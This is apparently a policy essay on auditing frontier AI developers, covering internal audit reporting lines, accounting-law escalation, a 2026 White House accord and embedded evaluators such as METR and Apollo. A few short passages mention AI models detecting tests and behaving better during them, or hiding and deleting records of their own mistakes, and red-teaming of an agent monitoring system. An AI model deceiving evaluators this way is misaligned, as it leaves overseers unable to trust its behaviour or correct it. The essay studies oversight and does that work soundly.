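Delaying a finding may matter as much as softening it. The Institute recommends that boards meet the chief audit executive privately at least once a year, and considers quarterly meetings better practice. Frontier developers release major models about every 110 days, according to figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). A finding that just missed a quarterly meeting could wait for most of a release cycle, and one that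 waited a year could be three models out of date. The chief audit executive can avoid these delays by contacting directors between meetings, but someone must first decide that a finding such as three skipped tests is serious enough to report early.

### Does a line to the board make auditors bolder?

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud at a company. Some reported to management and others to the board's audit committee. Those reporting to the committee saw more personal threat in reporting a high risk, and they gave lower assessments of the risk. This contradicts the obvious prediction that auditors will speak more freely to directors than to the managers they are criticising.

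Internal auditors are employees, so they have reason to be wary of reporting bad news directly to the board's audit committee. A manager who hears the news privately can fix the problem and take the credit, but one who hears it in front of the board may be humiliated, and the auditor will still have to work with that manager. The committee can also put pressure on the auditor, since directors who receive an alarming report may have to act on it and may ask awkward questions about the evidence.

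The experiment used a hypothetical case, so nobody's job was really at risk, and it concerned fraud rather than AI safety. It still gives serious reason not to rely on a reporting line to the board alone. Reporting to directors exposes the auditor to retaliation, so the board has to protect the auditor from it.

Evidence from real companies is more favourable. For *Serving Two Masters*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) surveyed large American companies about how much power the audit committee had over internal audit relative to management, based on who received the auditors' reports, who could dismiss the chief audit executive and who controlled the budget. Where the committee had more power, internal audit teams spent a larger share of their budgets on checking internal controls. This is a correlation, and companies that cared about controls may have chosen both. The study also measured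 what the auditors worked on, not whether they reported what they found.

The two studies can both be right. The experiment changed who received the assessment, whereas the survey also covered who controlled the team's jobs and money. A developer that sends its auditors' reports to the board but lets managers control their careers would expose the auditors without protecting them much. IoD, New Zealand's institute of directors, supported a reporting line to the board during consultation on the new rules but accepted that it could create tensions within organisations.

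### Boeing's certification staff

The best-known case of employees reporting to the wrong people comes from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. These employees act for a regulator rather than a board, so they are not internal auditors, but they face a similar conflict between the body whose authority they exercise and the company that employs them.

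From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before that, the FAA had appointed such employees individually, and they had dealt with it directly. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under the newer system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

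A committee of the US House of Representatives, which published its final report in 2020, found several instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass important information on to the agency. The committee also published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of these employees who responded, 39% said they perceived undue pressure and, perhaps more worryingly, 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

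The survey shows that legal authority from a regulator had not made these employees feel safe from their managers. The crashes had many causes, including poor design assumptions and weak oversight by the FAA, and the survey doesn't prove that pressure was one of them. Brundage and colleagues count the 737 MAX among their reasons for thinking that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest.

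Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a large-aircraft manufacturer selects for this work, and it assigns its own advisers to them. The law forbids companies to stop these employees from talking to the FAA. It also forbids supervisors to interfere with their work, for example by harassing or threatening them, and allows fines for supervisors who do.

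Congress thus reduced the company's control over appointments and communication but left the employees on the company's payroll. This was a compromise, because moving them all to the FAA would have removed the conflict but required the regulator to recruit and keep many more specialists. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to let the board or a regulator approve each internal auditor and to punish managers who pressure auditors. The auditors could remain the developer's employees under both measures.

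### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied the idea to AI developers early on, in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). "AGI labs" are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett looked at public information about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none of the three seemed to have an internal audit team. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, did have one, as did Microsoft and Meta. A parent's team could examine an AI subsidiary, but it might also spend all its time on accounts and data centres.

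Schuett's main argument is that directors depend on the people they are meant to supervise. Many directors work part-time and learn about the company from its senior managers. A head of research whose career would benefit from a release has a reason to play down its risks. Even an honest risk manager can use a bad method without realising it. In Schuett's scheme, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate.

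Schuett also suggested that the team could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could go to colleagues who don't answer to the research lead, without taking secrets outside the company. Schuett acknowledged that internal auditors don't typically do this. The role would also severely test their independence, since an engineer threatened by a manager would want to know whether the auditors could be threatened too.

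The proposed team would start with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, growing to between three and five staff over two years. They would read documents, attend meetings, interview engineers and run their own tests, such as asking an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone noticed, or recalculating a risk estimate themselves. Schuett doubted that anyone had all the skills needed to lead or staff the team, and suggested hiring both experienced auditors who could learn about AI and AI governance specialists who could learn auditing.

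Schuett admitted that it is uncertain how much of this would work. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but he claimed different benefits for AI developers. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that AI developers should have an internal audit team. This shows that the idea was popular among people who think about AI governance, but it isn't evidence that internal audit reduces risk. Internal audit would also cost money and could delay releases by weeks or months, although delaying a release because of a real flaw is part of its purpose.

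The public evidence has improved only a little since then. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of assurance covering a frontier developer's governance as a whole, rather than particular models or its information security. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that some companies maintain internal audit functions with "some operational independence from product teams", which does not amount to reporting to the board.

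A board committee doesn't solve the problem Schuett described either, because its information can still come from management. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with authority to delay a release, but the company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations. An internal audit team could check those briefings.

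### In-house, shared and outsourced teams

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, set out choices for developers putting the general idea into practice, including who should do the work. A company can employ the whole team, hire an outside firm, or keep a chief audit executive and some staff and bring in specialists for particular audits. In all three cases, the board remains responsible for overseeing internal audit under the Institute's rules.

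| Team | Concern about independence | Security risk | Likely access |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Low | Deep, inside the company's own secure systems |
| Shared | Low | Medium | Employees can see the most sensitive material, specialists perhaps only part of it |
| Outsourced | Low | High | Broad only if the company shares secrets with an outside firm |

The ratings are Gomez and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. They rate in-house teams lower on independence mainly because outsiders may see the company as assessing itself. Recruitment can also create a self-review threat, because the people who best understand a developer's safeguards may have built them. In a related case, when a chief audit executive temporarily takes on another job, the Institute requires an independent third party to provide assurance over the area that job covers during the assignment and for 12 months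 afterwards.

Outsourcing internal audit may provide less independence than it appears to. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an outside provider may also sell the company consulting or software. If managers choose the provider and renew its contract, the problems of paying outside firms remain, even if the provider's staff are called "internal audit". Outsourcing can still be a sensible way to start. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced team in 2018 to a shared one and then to a largely in-house one by 2024.

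Gomez and colleagues prefer the shared arrangement with an internal chief audit executive because it lets a company decide who sees what. In their example, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR relied mostly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence. That protects secrets but limits how much credibility the outside specialist adds, because readers still depend on the company's employees if no one else has seen the evidence.

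Another choice is what to audit. Gomez and colleagues separate checks on models, on the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and on governance, meaning who makes decisions and whether they follow the rules. The skipped cyberattack tests would be a governance matter. Governance audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, so a small team could sensibly start with them. But they can be misleading if auditors look only at documents. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had written procedures for handling security risks in 2017 but failed to fix a known weakness, which hackers then used. An auditor will learn much more by comparing a developer's release policy with its test records than by asking whether the policy exists.

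Internal audits are hard to time. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, which would mean one audit for about every three major releases if releases are 110 days apart. Quarterly audits would be more current, but engineers and safety staff would spend a lot of time answering questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding short, unscheduled reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, which would provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks. Even that is slow if the company wants to release the model next week, so the board would need to be willing to wait.

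The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that many frontier developers have signed, already pushes developers towards some form of internal assurance. Commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, requires a signatory to decide and document who is responsible for checking that its handling of systemic risks is adequate. The results must go to the management body, such as the board. The White House accord of September 2026 likewise envisages an internal team and a board committee.

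Commitment 8 lets each company choose how to organise and staff this work. One signatory could set up an audit team whose leader only the board can remove, while another could give the task to someone whose career depends on the chief executive. Both could send a report to the board, but the first report would be worth much more. A reader who knew only that each company had assigned the responsibility couldn't tell the two arrangements apart.

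### When founders or investors control the board

All of this assumes that directors want to hear bad news and will act on it. At a young company, the founder may have chosen the directors or may control enough votes to replace them. Investors on the board may hope for a new model before the next funding round. Gomez and colleagues cite the difficulty of preserving independence in "fast-moving, founder-led organizations" among the tensions Schuett identified.

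The Institute's rules don't guarantee that internal auditors are independent. If a company's structure prevents independence, the chief audit executive must document the problem and any safeguards that might help. If a company has no board or similar body, the rules treat whoever is at the top as the board, and that may be the head of the organisation. This is reasonable for a standard that has to work in family firms and small charities, but it means a company can have a properly documented reporting line that leads back to the person under audit.

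The usual defense of internal auditors is that they see more than outsiders do. They work at the company all year, know which engineers to ask and can look at unreleased models without negotiating access. Schuett adds that they learn about the company's norms and culture, which rarely appear in documents. In an invented example, if an in-house team found 60% of serious problems and reported 60% of those to the board, the directors would hear about 36 problems in every 100. If an outside auditor found 30% and reported 90% of those, the directors would hear about 27. With these numbers, a board that wants to know what is going on should prefer the in-house team.

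Whether the reply works depends on what the founder already knows. Suppose a team leader skipped the cyberattack tests to meet a deadline and told nobody. A founder who controls the board would probably want to know, if only because a serious incident could ruin the company. Investors would have the same reason. Internal audit could be very useful here, and the founder's control might even help, since one person could order an immediate fix.

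Suppose the founder ordered the staff to skip the tests. The auditors would be reporting that decision to a board whose most powerful member had made it. Better access would let them document the decision more fully, but nobody above them would want to reverse it. Under the Institute's rules, the board, not the audit team, decides what to do about the risk. Schuett notes that a chief audit executive also needs permission to share reports outside the company.

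This is why Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit functions, on their own, "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance". They are concerned with customers, insurers, governments and others outside the company, who would hear about none of the 36 problems unless the company chose to tell them. The judgement seems right for those outsiders, but it isn't a reason for developers to go without internal audit. An outside auditor would be much more likely to notice that "three releases went out untested" had become "some documentation was incomplete" if they could question the in-house team privately and compare its first drafts with what the board received.

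## Where outside auditors send their findings

An outside auditor who notices that managers have softened a finding still has to tell someone, and the choice of whom to tell matters a great deal. Suppose an auditor is checking a filter that stops a developer's model from helping with cyberattacks. The company has told its customers and board that the filter is always on. The auditor discovers that an engineer switched it off for one group of customers three weeks ago, while tracing the cause of slow responses, and forgot to switch it back on. The company's statements have been false since then, and nobody has looked at what those customers asked the model to do.

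### Four recipients

The auditor could take this finding to managers, to an independent board committee, to a regulator or to the public.

| Recipient | How the finding can stall | What the auditor can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Managers dispute the wording, ask for more tests or refuse permission to publish | Go to the board, or resign |
| Independent board committee | Directors put off a meeting, or decide to accept the risk | Go to the full board, then outside if a law or contract allows it |
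| Regulator | Officials shelve the report or keep it secret | Publish, if a law or contract allows it |
| The public | The company redacts or delays the report before it comes out | Dispute the redactions in public |

Managers can usually act on a finding fastest. An engineer could restore a disabled filter within minutes, whereas a committee might not meet for weeks. Some outside evaluators therefore work mainly for the company's own staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's "primary audience" at OpenAI is the company's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Reporting to managers becomes a problem when they would rather keep a finding secret. A confidentiality clause may stop an auditor that resigns in protest from explaining why.

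A board committee can order managers to go beyond restoring the filter, for example by searching three weeks of records. But if a founder controls the board, the auditor may have nobody higher to turn to inside the company.

A company doesn't control its regulator, but officials can also suppress findings. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework it was drafting for vetting frontier models before release, and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Findings made under a secret framework would probably stay secret. Officials may also distrust the auditor. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration had been sceptical of the leading evaluators because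 of their ideological leanings, and that David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

Publication works indirectly, through customers who leave, journalists who ask questions and legislators who hold hearings, because the public can't order anyone to switch a filter on. It is also the hardest route to reverse, since a company can't recall a report that thousands of people have read.

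An auditor can report findings to more than one recipient. American law on company accounts sets a fixed order for reporting to managers, directors and a regulator, with deadlines for the last steps.

### How American law treats the auditors of company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act changed who controls the auditor of a company listed on an American stock exchange. The company must have an audit committee of independent directors, who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. This committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management. The committee can also hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

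The outside auditor reports directly to the board's audit committee. Its report must cover any alternative accounting treatments it discussed with managers and say which one the auditor preferred. So if a finance chief talks the auditor out of a stricter treatment, the directors should still hear about it. No such requirement applies when managers at an AI developer persuade internal auditors that a skipped test was unimportant.

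The Act moves the power to dismiss the auditor from the managers under audit to directors, who may still like those managers or owe their seats to them. The company still pays for the audit, so the auditor remains financially dependent on it.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act deals with an auditor who comes across signs that the company has broken the law. Congress added the procedure in 1995. It works like a ladder:

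1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
3. The auditor then considers whether the act has a material effect on the accounts, whether managers and the board have failed to put it right in good time, and whether that failure would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report. If all of this is true, the auditor must report its conclusions to the full board.
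4. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns has to send the report anyway.

If the board receives the auditor's conclusions on a Monday, the SEC should know by Wednesday, whatever the company does. The earlier steps have no fixed deadlines, so managers who want to stall will do it during those steps, by arguing about whether the act was illegal or whether their response was adequate.

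The law also protects the auditor from being sued by investors over what it writes in a report to the SEC under this procedure. An auditor that wilfully fails to report can be fined, so one that is afraid of losing a client can truthfully say that it has to report.

### The same ladder at an AI developer

Section 10A covers audits of accounts, so an AI auditor who found the switched-off filter would have neither the duty nor the protection. A possible version for AI developers follows. Its one-day deadlines come from section 10A, and the week for repairs is invented.

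| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday | The auditor confirms that the filter is off, tells the head of safety and sends the same written finding to the board committee |
| Tuesday | Engineers restore the filter; the committee gives managers until next Monday to search the records and correct what the company told its customers |
| Second Monday | Managers have done neither |
| Second Tuesday | The auditor sends its conclusions to the full board |
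| Second Wednesday | The company's deadline for notifying a regulator passes |
| Second Thursday | The auditor sends the regulator its own report |

The regulator would hear about the finding ten days after its discovery. If auditors sent the finding to managers and directors on the same day and in the same words, managers would have less opportunity to soften it.

Some parts of section 10A would not suit AI audits. Its test depends on illegality and the effect on the company's accounts, so if a switched-off filter broke no law and cost the company almost nothing, the auditor would never have to report it beyond the audit committee. An AI version would need a safety test instead. For instance, it could require escalation whenever a company has made a false statement about a safeguard that its own policy treats as essential. That would cover the filter without sending minor faults, such as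 a broken dashboard, to a regulator.

More seriously, a company can stay off the upper rungs by fixing the problem. If managers had searched the records and told customers by the second Monday, the regulator would never have heard about the failure. This makes some sense in accounting, because investors mostly need the accounts to be right in the end. But a customer could have used the unfiltered model to attack a hospital during those three weeks, and restoring the filter wouldn't undo the attack. A reporting ladder for AI should therefore require companies to report some failures even after they have fixed them.

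A week may also be much too long. If managers refused to restore the filter, the auditor would need permission to report this to a regulator the same day, and a regulator would have to exist to receive the report.

### The White House Accord

The nearest American equivalent for AI is a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Eastland lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company signed as xAI.

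The accord contains four "layers of controls and audits", and most of its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company agrees to:

1. monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems in unintended ways;
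2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended;
4. designate an independent board committee to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that managers fix what the auditors find.

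The third layer should catch a failure like a switched-off filter, and under the fourth layer the finding would go to directors. The accord sets out no further step. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the accord has no rule about what the committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem, and no requirement to publish the audit. The accord designates no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding".

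The signatories also left open who chooses the auditor. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee must appoint the auditor and set its pay. The accord's committee oversees the work, receives reports and makes sure problems get fixed, but it need not be involved in hiring the auditor. A company could let its head of safety pick the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide on renewal, and still comply with the accord. As the National Law Review notes, the accord also contains no standards for independence or qualifications.

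Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not contain a common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Their engineers know a lot that belongs in such standards, but this arrangement also means that the companies will help write the criteria for their own audits.

Audit firms have complained about these gaps, though they have a commercial interest in filling them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications she recommends, while small non-profits that have never sought accreditation might not. Her reading of the accord is still correct, and her proposal that each report make its scope and limitations clear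 would be useful whoever does the audits. A customer reading a favourable report on the filter could then see whether the auditor had checked it for every group of customers or only for one.

The text's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify" these steps in law. Congress could make them stronger by adding a regulator and deadlines, without changing the four layers.

### What the signatories have done since

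Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced METR's access to the company's systems and mentioned the accord. It also named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and Accenture as evaluators, and said the company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside assessors supported its commitments under the accord.

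Whether this work meets the third layer depends on its scope. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An assessor who kept to that scope could do excellent work and never find a filter switched off for customers. SecureBio's current job at Anthropic is also narrow, a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report.

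The six companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. CNA's account of the White House statement names no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX (which took part in place of xAI).

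A company could hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets, so its managers would probably choose it. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia could avoid this fairly easily because, as listed companies, they already have audit committees for their accounts. Those committees could appoint an AI auditor in the meantime, although directors who are good at reading balance sheets may need help judging the candidates.

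OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the best-known board committee of this kind, can delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The accord doesn't require a committee to have any power that definite. That power wouldn't help much with the switched-off filter, because customers were already using the model. For that, a committee would need the authority to restrict a released model, and would need to hear from the auditor directly instead of through the leaders who brief it.

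### Who controls the published report

Evaluators have no regulator to send their findings to, so they have bargained hard over what they can publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared it could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

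Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving it broader rights after its review. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

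Under METR's terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. A day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers in general allow timely publication and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are similar in some ways. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

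An auditor's right to point out a redaction gives readers useful information even when they can't see what was removed. Suppose that 10% of an auditor's findings are serious, and that the developer redacts 60% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 findings, it would redact 6 serious ones and 18 others. A reader who saw a marked redaction could then infer a 25% chance that it hid something serious, up from 10%. If the auditor had to cut the passage without leaving a mark, the reader wouldn't know to ask about it. But if the developer redacted 60% of all findings, the chance would fall back to 10%, so an auditor also needs limits on what the developer can redact.

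Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But suppose the auditor first heard about the filter from an engineer at lunch. To publish that account without other evidence, the auditor would have to ask the company to confirm it, and managers might easily guess who had talked. An engineer who foresaw this might keep quiet. It would be safest for the auditor to check the filter's records before asking for an attestation.

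These agreements allow evaluators to publish their findings but, unlike section 10A's rules for auditors, don't require them to report any. An evaluator can therefore leave out a damaging finding, and a developer that can decide whether to invite the evaluator back has some influence over that choice. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. A good standard would require evaluators to disclose some findings, such as a false public statement about a safeguard.

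### Publication and secrecy

Developers have real reasons to keep some information confidential. Anthropic argues that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its answer is to show evaluators much of this material and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The security argument mostly supports delaying publication. Announcing that a group of customers had no filter would be reckless while the filter was still off, but an attacker would gain little from the news once engineers had restored it. Software security researchers already give companies time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. An auditor should permanently leave out details that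 stay dangerous, such as a reliable method for getting round a filter, but it can nearly always publish its conclusion.

Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the same information may be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about risk. If a new training method made a model better at programming but also taught it to hide its mistakes, an auditor couldn't explain the danger properly without describing the method. A report saying only that "aspects of training raise concerns" would protect the secret but be nearly useless. One solution is to give the full report to the board and a regulator, publish a shorter version, and have someone outside the company compare the two. The public would then depend on that person's judgement, which is better than depending on the company's.

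Companies may also want secrecy because of lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Opponents in court could quote a published audit, so a developer facing a lawsuit has more reason to fight over its wording. Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR. Any company may properly keep its lawyers' advice private, but managers could put lawyers in charge of investigating the filter and then treat the results as privileged. American courts generally protect communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so an auditor with its own access to the records could still establish when the filter was off.

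Auditors don't always need to publish their findings. The pollution audits in Gujarat worked through a regulator with real power over the plants. Under the accord, no federal agency has comparable authority over American AI developers, so if directors ignore a finding, the auditor's best remaining option is usually to publish it.

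## Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually seen little more than a finished model shortly before its release, which limits what they can find and publish. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access like that of the company's own staff, so they should find more problems and find them earlier. But they also work every day among the people they are judging, and depend on them for a desk, a laptop and answers to their questions.

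### What an evaluator can see from inside

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every AI agent it runs. Models can also detect tests and behave better during them.

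Suppose that in March, halfway through training, a model starts deleting records of its own mistakes. By June it has learned to do this without leaving traces, so an outside evaluator who tests the finished model finds nothing. An embedded evaluator could have read the March records, asked the engineer in charge what had changed, and warned the company before training continued.

Talking with engineers may matter more to an auditor than reading the company's records. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

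Even short stays have been productive. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reported in October 2026 that they had found new weaknesses. OpenAI gave the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack much less time, at first two days on site and later six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

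The company can make an embedded evaluator's work difficult without breaking any agreement. A login might stop working for a week, or a manager might forget to invite the evaluator to the meeting where engineers discuss a failed test. An evaluator who needs small favours every day has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who grant them. Employees can also become wary of helping, as they reportedly did at OpenAI after it dismissed staff who had dealt with evaluators.

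An embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account might see slightly better behavior than customers do. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI developer. Evaluators can check for this by repeating some tests under other identities.

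### The pledges and what followed

In his pledge of 12 September 2026, Amodei offered embedded evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman matched the pledge the same day, promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

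By early December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Developer and evaluator | Access | Length | Who pays the evaluator | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with offices, company computers and internal tools | Undisclosed | METR, from donations | No company veto; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Still being settled; less than METR has | Undisclosed | Anthropic | More limited than METR's rights |
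| OpenAI: Apollo | Six people; agreed models, periods and staff | Four months | Unclear | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Records and saved copies of the model from one large training run | Undisclosed | METR, from donations | Detailed terms unclear |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Undisclosed | Unclear | Detailed terms unclear |
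| OpenAI: Goodfire | Internal models and training runs | Undisclosed | Unclear | Will publish some findings |

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

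Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects also can't see what the six embedded evaluators are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but if METR's managers can't see the work either, nobody else at METR can easily tell whether the six have become too friendly with Anthropic.

It's too early to judge the arrangement by its results. METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the team began working inside the company, but it was already reviewing such reports a year earlier, so the two reviews don't show what embedding adds.

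OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo's team may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold data just because it looks bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the deal.

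Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the approved list. That could easily deter the people evaluators most need to hear from. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

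Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) A developer needs some control over who enters its offices, since a spy could pose as an evaluator. But if it could refuse anyone, it could also keep out a researcher known for harsh reports. A better rule would let developers object only on security grounds and require them to give the evaluator's employer a written reason.

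METR's work at OpenAI will cover less than METR proposed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but only under "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" that OpenAI hasn't defined publicly. In November, there was only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, because assessors who can talk only to approved staff about agreed subjects have little of the access an employee has. Still, four months inside the company is a large improvement on six days, and OpenAI calls the programme a first phase.

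Goodfire's position is the most awkward. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which would create a self-review threat if it later assessed the resulting models. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose owners might one day sell to the developer has far more at stake than a fee.

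### The open letter's five conditions

The limits on ownership, results-based pay and other business that more than 100 researchers proposed on 18 September come from AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, whose employers could benefit from more embedding. They want frontier developers to accept at least these conditions:

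1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They stay within those limits, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain how their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can communicate promptly with the board, without a filter, and can publish subject to narrow redactions within a time limit.
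4. Developers can't retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

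The independence condition deals directly with the *self-interest threat*, but it still allows the developer to pay evaluators a flat fee, so they may still hope for another contract. It covers the *self-review threat* only if evaluators recognise their earlier work, including unpaid work, as a conflict.

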